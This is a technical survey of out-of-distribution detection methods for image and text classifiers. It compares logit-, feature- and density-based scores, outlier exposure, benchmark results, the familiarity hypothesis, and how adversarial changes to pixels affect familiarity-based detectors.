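None of these training methods guarantees low confidence on an unfamiliar input, so engineers often add a separate check. They compute a score that should be high for inputs like the training data and low for others, and the system rejects any input whose score falls below a threshold. Researchers call this check an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. Engineers usually build it on an ordinary trained classifier, without examples of the unfamiliar inputs it should catch.

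Two common measures of a detector's performance are the AUROC, which here measures how well its scores separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and the false positive rate at 95%, or pass rate for short. The pass rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested the same score on two separate problems: predicting whether a classifier will get an input wrong, and deciding whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data.

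### Scores computed from the logits

Their score was ordinary softmax confidence, or maximum softmax probability:

$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

*Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) states the assumption behind using class probabilities to detect out-of-distribution inputs. A classifier should give one class a high probability when the input is familiar, and spread the probability more evenly over the known classes when it is unfamiliar.

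A classifier can be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs and still be more confident on most familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave random noise an average softmax confidence of 91%, but its confidence on real digits was usually higher, so the AUROC for distinguishing digits from noise by confidence was 0.90.

ODIN, a method from 2018, also starts from softmax. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, describe it as temperature scaling with an added step that alters the input. It divides the logits by a temperature T, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the winning probability, and then runs the network again:

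$$s_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = \max_k p_k(\tilde{x};T), \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\big)$$

Here ŷ is the class the network chose and ε is the step size. The assumption is that this step raises confidence more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones.

The maximum logit leaves softmax out altogether:

$$s_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_k z_k(x)$$

It assumes that a familiar object provides strong evidence for at least one class, whatever the scores of the others.

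Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits. With the temperature set to 1, the energy of an input is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$$

The energy of an input, E(x), is the negative logarithm of the sum of the model's exponentiated logits. Softmax divides by the same sum, but only to make the probabilities add up to 1. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so detectors use −E(x) as the score.

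Three sets of logits show how the scores differ.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.9999 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 3, −7, −7 | 0.9999 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 10.7 |

The first two rows have the same softmax probabilities but different maximum logits and energies, because these two scores also depend on the overall level of the logits, which is seven points lower in the second row. Temperature scaling can't separate the rows, since dividing by T scales the differences between logits equally in both.

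The third row could be an image with equally strong evidence for a cat and a dog. Softmax confidence falls to 0.50, so a softmax detector may reject the image as unfamiliar. The image counts as familiar under the other two scores.

Liu and colleagues derived the exact relation:

$$\log \max_k p_k(x) = E(x) + \max_k z_k(x)$$

The logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the maximum logit plus the energy. On familiar inputs, the maximum logit tends to be higher and the energy lower, so the two terms partly cancel. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" gives the example of a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, whose softmax confidence was 1.0 for a photograph of a known kind and 0.99 for a picture of a house number. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11, respectively.

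Across six sets of unfamiliar images, switching from the softmax score to the energy score cut the average share that passed as familiar from 51% to 33%. But the average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell for textures and house numbers. The overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, evidently carries some information about familiarity, but how much it helps depends on the images and the measure.

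Liu and colleagues argue that energy follows the probability density of the inputs, but ordinary training supports this only weakly. Adding the same number to every logit of an image changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities or the training loss, so the loss doesn't directly train the network to raise the logits together on familiar images. The logits' overall level is often higher on those images anyway, but this pattern could fail on a new kind of input.

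### Scores computed from the features

Other detectors look one step earlier, at the activations that feed the last layer. Call this list of numbers e(x). The Mahalanobis score takes the training examples of each class c, computes their average μ_c, and measures how far a new input lies from the nearest average:

$$d(x) = \min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary around their class averages, and its inverse scales the distance so that a deviation counts for less on a feature that varies more. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another, unrelated to it, has a standard deviation of 1. An input 10 units from the average on only the first feature gets a distance of 1, while one 10 units from the average on only the second gets 100. The method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cluster and that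 all clusters have the same shape.

A nearest-neighbour score drops the assumption about shape. It measures the distance from the input to the k-th closest training example:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert e(x) - e(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

The detector has to store the features of the training examples and search them for every new input. Zhang and colleagues point out that this takes memory, and that stored features may let an attacker recover private training data.

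Distance in feature space is the score closest to the everyday idea of familiarity, but like the Bayesian last layer, it can reflect only features the network has learned.

### Training on outlier examples

Outlier exposure changes the network itself. Engineers collect images that belong to none of the known classes and train the network to give each class the same probability on them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labelled images}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{outliers, equal probabilities}}$$

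The weight α sets how much the outliers count in training. Hein and colleagues tried a similar method that trains on noise images, while outlier exposure uses real pictures. Outlier exposure relies on the assumption that later unfamiliar inputs will resemble the outliers used in training.

Training on outliers can greatly improve detection. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with outliers from a huge collection of small web images cut the average share of out-of-distribution images accepted as familiar from 51% to 8.5%. A variant that trained the model to give familiar images and outliers different energy scores lowered that share to 3.3%.

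In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with outliers from 597 other classes. The network became better at detecting most kinds of new category, though not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. But its accuracy on altered or differently collected pictures of the known classes was more than 10% lower than that of a normally trained network. Zhang and colleagues measured a drop of only about 0.4 points on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, so an engineer who tested only on those would probably miss the larger drop.

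Li and colleagues also tested the "none of these" class. They trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups. It failed to put hamsters and mice there, because they are more like porcupines than like anything in the extra class.

### Does probability density measure familiarity?

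Distance to the training examples is a rough substitute for probability density, which is high where examples are crowded together. Generative models learn the distribution of their training data, and many can estimate this density for a new input. It would then seem natural to define an unfamiliar input as one with low density.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs by their likelihood under a density model can fail badly, as Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, density models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to likelihoods that depend mostly on relations between neighbouring pixels and little on what the image depicts. An image with large, even areas can therefore get a high likelihood whatever it shows, because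 its pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem with a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, trained on ImageNet. They added noise to pictures of textures and had the model restore them. The model often restored them accurately even though it had never trained on them, so the restoration error was useless for detecting textures. The error worked reasonably well for detecting photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals.

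One might blame the models and hope that better ones will work. But a perfect density model can also rank inputs wrongly, because density answers only half of the question. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x comes from a new source and not from the old one are

$$\frac{P(\text{new}\mid x)}{P(\text{old}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

where π is the share of inputs that come from the new source. A density model of the training data supplies only p_old.

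Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new numbers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The value −3 has a very low density under the familiar curve, so a density detector rejects it. But if familiar and new numbers are equally common, −3 is about 3,000 times more likely to be familiar than new. The value 1.5 has a density about 29 times higher than −3 under the familiar curve, yet it is 2.7 times more likely to be new than familiar.

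With the correct density model, the AUROC for distinguishing familiar from new numbers is about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the centre of the familiar numbers far to the left describes them very badly but reaches a higher AUROC, 0.92. It scores larger numbers as more unusual, which helps only because the new numbers happen to lie to the right.

Li and colleagues fitted bell-shaped clusters to the features of ImageNet images, as the Mahalanobis method does, and then gradually replaced the clusters' measured shape with a sphere. As they did this, the fit to familiar images got worse, but detection of new categories steadily improved.

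#### The densest point may be unlike any sample

When an input consists of many numbers, the point with the highest density can also be very unlike a typical sample. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Suppose each is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Density is highest where all 3,072 numbers are zero. It is roughly 10^667 times higher there than at an ordinary sample, but a random draw would almost never land near that point.

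Samples rarely fall close to zero because there is hardly any space there. The length of a sample is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and it is nearly always close to √3,072, or about 55. Most of the probability lies in a thin shell at that distance, where the density is tiny but the volume is enormous.

Researchers therefore proposed testing for typicality, meaning whether an input belongs to a region that contains most of the probability. This removes the paradox only for the properties they choose to test. A test based on length correctly classifies the all-zero point as extremely atypical. Its average value, however, is typical, because the average of a real sample is also very close to zero. A point with every value equal to 1 has exactly the right length, but its average is 55 standard deviations too high.

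#### Density depends on how the input is described

Li and colleagues also note that density changes when the same inputs are described in other units or coordinates. For example, if squares have sides evenly spread between 0 and 10 centimetres, those with sides of 1 and 9 centimetres have the same density when described by side length, but the smaller square has nine times the density of the larger one when they are described by area. This is because area changes more slowly with side length when the side is short.

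Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh raise a general objection to density scores in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. A reversible change in how inputs are described loses no information, but it can reorder their densities so that anomalies rank above normal inputs. No score that depends on density alone can therefore guarantee detection. The ratio p_new/p_old avoids this problem because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor, but using the ratio requires knowing something about the new inputs.

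Familiarity also depends on the level of description. Suppose half of the training pictures show dogs, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds, and half show cats, spread evenly over 10 breeds. A model that scores each picture by how common its breed is will rate any dog as 100 times rarer than any cat, while one that uses species will rate them as equally common. Species is the useful description for detecting foxes, but the training pictures don't show which description to use. Density therefore measures familiarity only under a description that someone has chosen, and raw pixels are a poor choice for most purposes.

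### Perplexity and other scores for text

A language model estimates the probability of a text, so perplexity is the obvious OOD score for writing. The objection that density depends on the choice of coordinates doesn't directly apply, because a sequence of tokens has a probability rather than a density. Perplexity still has the typicality problem, since a model can assign high probability to a text that is unlike typical samples from its training distribution.

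Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which has a perplexity of 1.67 per toss. An ordinary sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a higher perplexity, 1.96, even though only the all-heads sequence would look suspicious. Text that repeats one phrase over and over can have very low perplexity for the same reason.

How well perplexity works also depends on what is new about the text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes semantic shifts from background shifts. A background shift is a covariate shift in style or subject, as when a classifier of film reviews receives reviews of kitchen equipment. Across 14 pairs of datasets, density methods based on language modelling detected background shifts better than the classifier's confidence did, but were worse at detecting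 semantic shifts.

New vocabulary raises perplexity even when the classifier's task hasn't changed, while a request from an unknown category may use ordinary words and so may not raise it. Energy, a score computed from the logits, can help detect such requests. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) studied systems that sort users' requests by purpose and found that energy separated known from unknown kinds of request better than softmax confidence did.

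When a model generates text, a detector can score either the input or the output. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Jie Ren and colleagues found that perplexity was unreliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs to summarization and translation models. Distances between embeddings, the vectors in which a model represents a text, worked better. A model can respond to an unfamiliar document with a predictable sentence, and the perplexity of that sentence is then a poor indicator of how unfamiliar the document is.

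The models in these studies were much smaller than current chatbots. It is also harder to say which texts are out of distribution for a model trained on much of the public web.

### How well the scores do on benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 detection methods under the same conditions. Their benchmark divides unfamiliar images into near and far. The first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near images as those that differ from the training set only in category, and far images as those that also differ obviously in style or setting. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near images are photographs of other objects, and the far ones include digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

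The table gives AUROCs for how well each method distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar images. Outlier exposure has no ImageNet result because it was hard to find training outliers that did not overlap with the test images.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| ODIN | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
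| Maximum logit | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.95 | 0.96 | – | – |

No detection method is best everywhere. Nearest neighbours do better than the logit scores on CIFAR-10 but worse on out-of-distribution images close to ImageNet, where Mahalanobis distance is barely better than chance. The overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, helps detect images far from ImageNet but makes almost no difference elsewhere.

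In 2023, the best ImageNet score on far out-of-distribution inputs without any retraining was 0.96, from ASH, a method that removes most of a late layer's activations before the network computes its logits. ASH scored 0.78 on near out-of-distribution inputs, and 0.82 when the network had also trained on artificially altered images. More recently, *SpHOR* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2025) reports AUROC gains of up to 5.2% on a benchmark of closely related categories.

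For the benchmark's ImageNet tests, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets into near and far by how well existing detectors performed on them, so the lower scores on the near sets are partly a result of that sorting. The standard test also contains no altered pictures of known classes, although such pictures are common in practice.

A second test added blurred, restyled and re-collected pictures of known classes, which a good detector should accept. The AUROC of most methods on near-out-of-distribution images fell by more than 10 points, and that of softmax confidence fell from 0.76 to 0.61. Many detectors were reacting to a picture's style as well as its category.

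### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.54 for separating dogs from the known classes, where chance is 0.5. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled clear pictures of dogs "truck" about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

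"Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions" argues that a better formula will not fix the failures of detectors that rely on a classifier's logits or features. A logit score measures how unsure the network is about which known label to choose, and a feature score measures how far the input's features are from those seen in training. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. For example, a network trained only to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks need not learn what separates cats from dogs, so both scores may fail to flag a picture of a dog.

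The evidence on logit scores shows errors in both directions. Confidence is low for ImageNet photographs that show several objects, because the right label is unclear even though the images are familiar. The AUROC for separating these photographs from images of new categories was only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of stripes as about ordinary ImageNet images. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, the average pass rate for softmax confidence was 66.5%.

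If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that passes about 66% of unfamiliar inputs and rejects 5% of familiar ones will catch about 34 of the unfamiliar inputs. It will also reject 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs, so only about one in sixteen rejected inputs will be unfamiliar.

Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error in feature scores comes from the formula rather than the features. They trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector never has the unfamiliar ones, and took its remaining error as a limit for any feature score. The limit is approximate, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. By this estimate, a large part of the Mahalanobis score's error was avoidable in principle. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than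 10 points on average. But directions chosen to detect one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so an engineer who doesn't know which unfamiliar images will appear can't choose the right directions in advance.

Bayesian methods have a related problem, because the spread of plausible weights shrinks as the training set grows. In the last-layer method of Kristiadi and colleagues, this spread lowers the network's confidence. When Li and colleagues tested that method, detection got worse with more data and approached that of a network with a single set of weights. More pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks reduce uncertainty about the weights without making other objects less likely to appear.

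Larger networks do better, though. In the same tests, using the maximum logit as the score, a standard network trained on ImageNet failed to flag 80% of images from new categories, while a very large network trained first on images from across the internet failed to flag 45%. Some of the improvement may come from having seen the "new" categories before. Li and colleagues found that AUROC jumped for networks whose earlier training had included the image collection the test categories came from.

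*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that under several natural sets of conditions, for example when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no algorithm is guaranteed to learn to detect OOD inputs. It also gives conditions under which learning is possible, if the range of unfamiliar inputs is suitably restricted. Some restriction is necessary because training data alone may not determine which inputs to reject. For example, one company may want its cat-and-dog classifier to accept drawings and another may want it to reject them. If both have the same training photographs, no algorithm can satisfy both without further information.

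The strongest evidence for the defence is the benchmark results, though Zhang and colleagues published theirs two years before the critique. AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.96 on far out-of-distribution images show that a score can be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly the right thing. Li and colleagues accept that detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but object that an average is a poor guide to performance on the next kind of input. The results on stripes support them, since a detector with a good average on textures may be no better than chance on one class of them. The critique therefore seems right that these scores offer no guarantee, but it goes too far if it implies that they are useless even when engineers know which strange inputs are likely and can test on them.

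### Strange inputs and wrong answers

Much of the dispute is about what a detector is for. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results show that softmax confidence can predict errors well and detect unfamiliar inputs poorly, or the reverse.

| Task | Right against wrong answers | Familiar against unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.93 | 0.95 (scenes) |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 0.82 | 0.95 (product reviews) |
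| Sorting posts from 15 newsgroups | 0.89 | 0.75 (posts from five other newsgroups) |
| Tagging parts of speech in newspapers | 0.96 | 0.61 (blogs) |

The numbers are AUROCs for softmax confidence, and the right-against-wrong column uses familiar inputs only. The tagger's labels, such as noun, still apply to blogs, and it should be confident when it labels words there correctly. The low detection score in the last row is therefore not necessarily a failure. The newsgroup result is more worrying, because no available label is correct for a post from a group outside the original 15.

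The same distinction affects some of Li and colleagues' evidence. They took a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on sentences from image captions. A softmax confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted about 96% of the caption pairs. They count this as a failure, but the caption pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data. Without the model's accuracy on them, the result doesn't show whether its confidence was misplaced.

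In Zhang and colleagues' second test, including altered pictures lowered the ImageNet classifier's accuracy on known classes from 76% to 54%. Some of the lower confidence that counted against the softmax detector was therefore probably justified.

Ren and colleagues combined the two kinds of signal to decide which summaries and translations to release. The distance between embeddings indicates whether the input is unfamiliar, and perplexity helps rank the quality of the output. An engineer who uses one score for both tasks has to decide which mistakes matter more, because a threshold that catches new categories is generally not the one that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

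## Detecting missing familiar features rather than new ones

Logit-based detectors flag many unfamiliar images without having been trained on any. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that these detectors succeed by "detecting the absence of familiar learned features rather than the presence of novelty". On this view, a cat-and-dog classifier gives a fox a low score because the picture lacks some of the usual features of cats and dogs, and the network doesn't have to respond to anything distinctive about foxes.

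The hypothesis concerns open-set recognition, the task of labelling objects from known categories while flagging objects from new ones. If it is right, we should expect detectors to wrongly reject a known object when its usual features are hidden, and to wrongly accept a picture that contains something new if all the familiar features are there too.

### How a missing feature lowers a logit

The last layer of a classifier computes the logit of class k as a weighted sum:

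$$z_k(x) = b_k + \sum_j w_{jk}\,h_j(x)$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the activation of feature j, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of that feature for class k, and $b_k$ is a constant. Training raises the logit of the right class, so known objects come to activate features with large positive weights. If the network never learned a feature for something, the sum has no term for it.

Suppose the "cat" logit depends on three features, with weights of 2 for whiskers, 2 for pointed ears and 1 for fur, and a constant of zero. The middle columns show activations.

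| Picture | Whiskers | Pointed ears | Fur | "Cat" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Fox | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Octopus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat half hidden by a curtain | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Cat beside an octopus | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

If "cat" has the highest logit in every row and the detector rejects anything below 9, it rejects the fox and the octopus, but also the half-hidden cat, which scores lower than the fox. It accepts the cat with the octopus. The network has no feature for tentacles, so an octopus can affect the score only through the absence of whiskers, ears and fur.

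A logit can also fall because a feature is present in the picture, and the detector would then be responding to that feature. For example, if wheels have a negative weight for "cat", a new object with wheel-like parts activates the wheel feature and lowers the "cat" logit. Both explanations fit the formula, so Dietterich and Guyer measured which one happens.

### Which features go missing

In a network trained on some of the CIFAR-10 classes, about ten features were strongly active on a typical picture from a known class, and about six on a picture from a held-out class. That fits the hypothesis, but a count doesn't show whether the missing features were related to the object.

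Dietterich and Guyer took photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, blurred the main object and compared the network's activations before and after. Some features were more active when the object was visible, and others when it was blurred. Each feature also has a positive or negative weight for the class the network chose, so there are four types of feature. Those they call positive presence features respond to the object and raise the logit, so these should be weak on novel objects if the hypothesis is right.

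They then divided the difference between a novel image's logit and the average for known images among four types of feature. For one novel image, number 838, weak positive presence features accounted for 6.232 points and the other three types for 1.114, 0.050 and 0.130. About 83% of the difference therefore came from the type that the hypothesis is about. This is only one image, but across all the novel images, detection accuracy rose and fell with the contribution of the positive presence features.

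This analysis relies on the sign of each weight being meaningful, which isn't guaranteed, because adding the same number to a feature's weight for every class leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In this network, training started from small weights and kept pushing them towards zero, so each feature's weights summed to about zero over the classes. A positive weight therefore meant that the feature favoured that class over the others.

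### Maximum logit against Mahalanobis distance

Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that the maximum logit would detect new categories better than the Mahalanobis distance. A logit gives most weight to the features that matter for its own class. The Mahalanobis distance uses every feature, with the same weights for all classes, so irrelevant features can obscure the few that are missing. The table gives AUROCs for separating known from novel categories.

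| Dataset | Known and novel classes | Maximum logit | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 and 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 and 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 6 and 4 | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easy | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, hard | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

The same experiments included DICE, a method that sets 90% of the last layer's weights to zero, including all the negative ones. Its AUROC stayed within 0.05 of the maximum logit's on every dataset. Dietterich and Guyer mention this only as a sign that DICE helps little or not at all, but it is also decent evidence for their hypothesis, because detection barely worsened when only the strongest positive contributions were left.

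The Mahalanobis result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score was only 0.04 behind the maximum logit on the unfamiliar images closest to CIFAR-10. The test images were different, but the scoring formula alone can hardly explain a gap that shrinks from 0.29 to 0.04. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that how well the plain distance works depends on the network's architecture and training. Rescaling every image's features to the same overall length made it the best method for most of the strongest models.

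An experiment in *Mahalanobis++* suggests why the length of feature vectors matters. The researchers halved the length of unfamiliar images' feature vectors in a SwinV2 network, a kind of vision transformer, and left those of familiar images unchanged. The detector then classified every unfamiliar image as familiar. Weak activations lower the maximum logit, but they can also bring an image closer to the class averages. Where novel images activate features weakly, the missing features may therefore reduce the plain Mahalanobis distance and make the images seem familiar. That would explain the poor scores in the table, although Dietterich and Guyer attributed them to irrelevant features.

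### Are activations always weaker on novel images?

*T2FNorm* (2023) found that in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the features of familiar images had an average length of 0.9 to 1, against 0.15 for unfamiliar ones. The paper's explanation is that features specific to the known classes stay inactive for unfamiliar images. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) also describes shorter features as usual for unseen images, but notes that unrecognisable images, such as those evolved to fool networks, can activate a network's filters too.

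Other work found the opposite, that unfamiliar images have longer features. PostMax, a detector for large networks, divides the maximum logit by feature length, which helps only if this is true. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) reviews both sets of findings and reports no consistent pattern. Some known classes have shorter features than unfamiliar images do, and others have longer ones.

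The difference between ten and six active features may thus be typical of only some networks. This does not refute the hypothesis, which requires weaker contributions to the winning class, not weaker activity overall. An octopus could strongly activate features that have almost no weight in the "cat" logit. The maximum logit would still be low because the whiskers are missing, even though the network had responded to the octopus.

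### Training on extra classes

If detectors rely on the absence of familiar features, they should improve when the features become more specific to the known classes. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on CIFAR-100 with ten known classes and ten novel ones. They trained one network on only the ten known classes and another on those ten plus the remaining 80. Both detectors used only the logits of the ten known classes. Training on the extra classes raised the average AUROC over five random splits from 0.757 to 0.886.

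The features became more specialised. After ordinary training, every feature was active on at least 20% of the known-class images. After training with the extra classes, five features were active on at most 2% of those images, but twenty others were active on at least 70%, and Dietterich and Guyer could not say what those twenty were for. Novel images still activated fewer features than known-class images did. The Mahalanobis distance barely improved with the richer features, reaching 0.588.

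The improvement has another possible explanation. A network that trains on 80 extra classes learns to give the known classes low probabilities on pictures from those extra classes, much as in outlier exposure. A novel animal may then get a low logit for "dog" because it resembles the extra animals. An experiment could separate the explanations by comparing training with the 80 labels to training on the same pictures as unlabelled outliers. If the labels made no difference, specific features would be the less likely cause.

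### Half-hidden objects and unnoticed ones

Dietterich and Guyer also used the PASCAL VOC photographs to test the effect of hiding objects, since blurring an object completely is an extreme way of hiding it. With unblurred pictures, maximum logit separated known from novel objects with an AUROC of 0.671. Blurring only the known objects lowered the AUROC to 0.540 (95% confidence interval 0.509 to 0.571), so maximum logit hardly distinguished obscured familiar objects from new ones.

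Rejecting a blurred dog is a false alarm if the aim is to find new categories, but it may be quite reasonable as a warning about wrong answers, because the network would probably struggle to label the dog. The experiment doesn't show how often the network struggled with such images. An object with only one side hidden should lose fewer features than a blurred one.

The more worrying case is a new object beside a familiar one. Dietterich and Guyer argue that the familiar object will activate all its usual features, so the maximum logit will be high and the new object will go undetected. This follows from how logits work, but Dietterich and Guyer did not measure how often it happens. Softmax confidence does not help either. If an octopus appears beside a cat, for example, the octopus has no logit of its own to lower the cat's softmax probability.

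They suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately. That only moves the problem to the program that finds the objects, which must detect kinds of objects it wasn't trained on. They therefore propose looking for parts of a picture that seem interesting in a general way. If such a part activates fewer learned features than expected, it may contain something new.

Factories face a version of the same problem. A scratched part has nearly all the features of a good one, plus a scratch. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, try to detect the scratch by asking how much of the input a network's features account for. They use a type of network whose whole computation on a given image reduces to a single set of weights. The less those weights align with the image, the more of the image the network has left unexplained:

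$$s_{\text{novelty}}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(\theta(x),\,x\big)$$

Here θ(x) is that set of weights. The final score adds this novelty term to an ordinary distance from the training examples. On eight datasets, the combined score beat the strongest earlier method that relied on familiarity alone six times, tied once and lost once. The gains ran from 0.2 to 2.9 AUROC points and were largest on manufacturing defects. The networks also differed, so the novelty term may not account for all of the gains. On the defects, a specialised method that compares small patches of the image scored 99.1, against 89.3 for the combined score. Breaking a picture into parts, as Dietterich and Guyer suggest for two objects, seems to work better when the new thing is small.

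### Deliberately false familiarity

Dietterich and Guyer expected that an attacker could easily hide a new object with small changes to the pixels, since raising one logit is enough. They thought an attacker might also be able to cause false alarms, but this requires lowering the logits of many classes at once. In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues tested both attacks on a network trained on 20 classes from TinyImageNet, with 180 other classes as novel. Before any attack, the maximum logit separated known from novel images with an AUROC of 0.83.

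An attacker who knew which images were novel cut the AUROC to 0.12 by raising only those images' logits, and to 0.01 with a more flexible method. Lowering only the logits of known images cut it to 0.34, and to 0.06 with the more flexible method. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranked novel images as more familiar than known ones.

But when the attacker altered all images in the same way, raising the logits damaged the AUROC less than lowering them did, because the scores of known and novel images rose together and mostly kept their order. Real detectors, however, use a fixed threshold. After the logits were raised, the typical image scored higher than 99% of the original images, so a threshold set beforehand would have let nearly everything through, even though the AUROC stayed fairly high.

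Enevoldsen and colleagues also asked whether such changes affect novel and known images differently, as ODIN roughly assumes. The size of the effect separated the two with an AUROC of 0.81, but it mostly repeated the information in the original logit. Dietterich and Guyer found no support for ODIN's assumption in their experiments either.

These attacks confirm that false familiarity is easy to produce in one small network whose parameters the attacker knows. They are weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because attackers can manipulate ordinary classifications in much the same way.

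### The familiarity trap

A classifier can mistake a new object for a known one without an attacker's involvement if the two look alike. In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) use the term "familiarity trap" for a classifier's tendency to confuse novel categories with similar known ones at high confidence. This matters, for example, when a new species of mushroom resembles an edible one.

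The researchers measured the effect with photographs from iNat2021, which covers 10,000 species. They trained one network on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species. Both networks were trained from scratch, so neither could have been exposed to the novel species in earlier training. They then grouped the novel species by distance from the nearest known species in the biological classification, from one step (the same genus) to seven (plants and fungi).

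For birds one step away, the AUROC of the maximum logit was only 0.68, and for insects it was 0.75. Detection generally got easier with distance, as expected if distant species share fewer features with known ones, but it got harder again at seven steps. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs, so the networks had become familiar with them even though they were never labeled. If so, familiarity depends on everything in the training pictures, and a list of the known classes is a poor guide to what a detector will catch.

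The maximum logit did best from one to six steps, and disagreement between several networks did best at seven. The hypothesis may explain the result at seven steps. Dietterich and Guyer expected averaging over uncertain weights to bring only modest improvements if all the models share the same features, and they expected larger improvements from models that learn different features. Networks trained from different starting points may learn somewhat different features.

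Lang and colleagues also trained networks to avoid features that whole groups of species share. This raised the AUROC for the closest birds from 0.68 to 0.70 but made distant species harder to detect. The improvement fits the idea that specific features help with close relatives. The small gain suggests that it is hard to learn which features a sister species will lack without pictures of that species.

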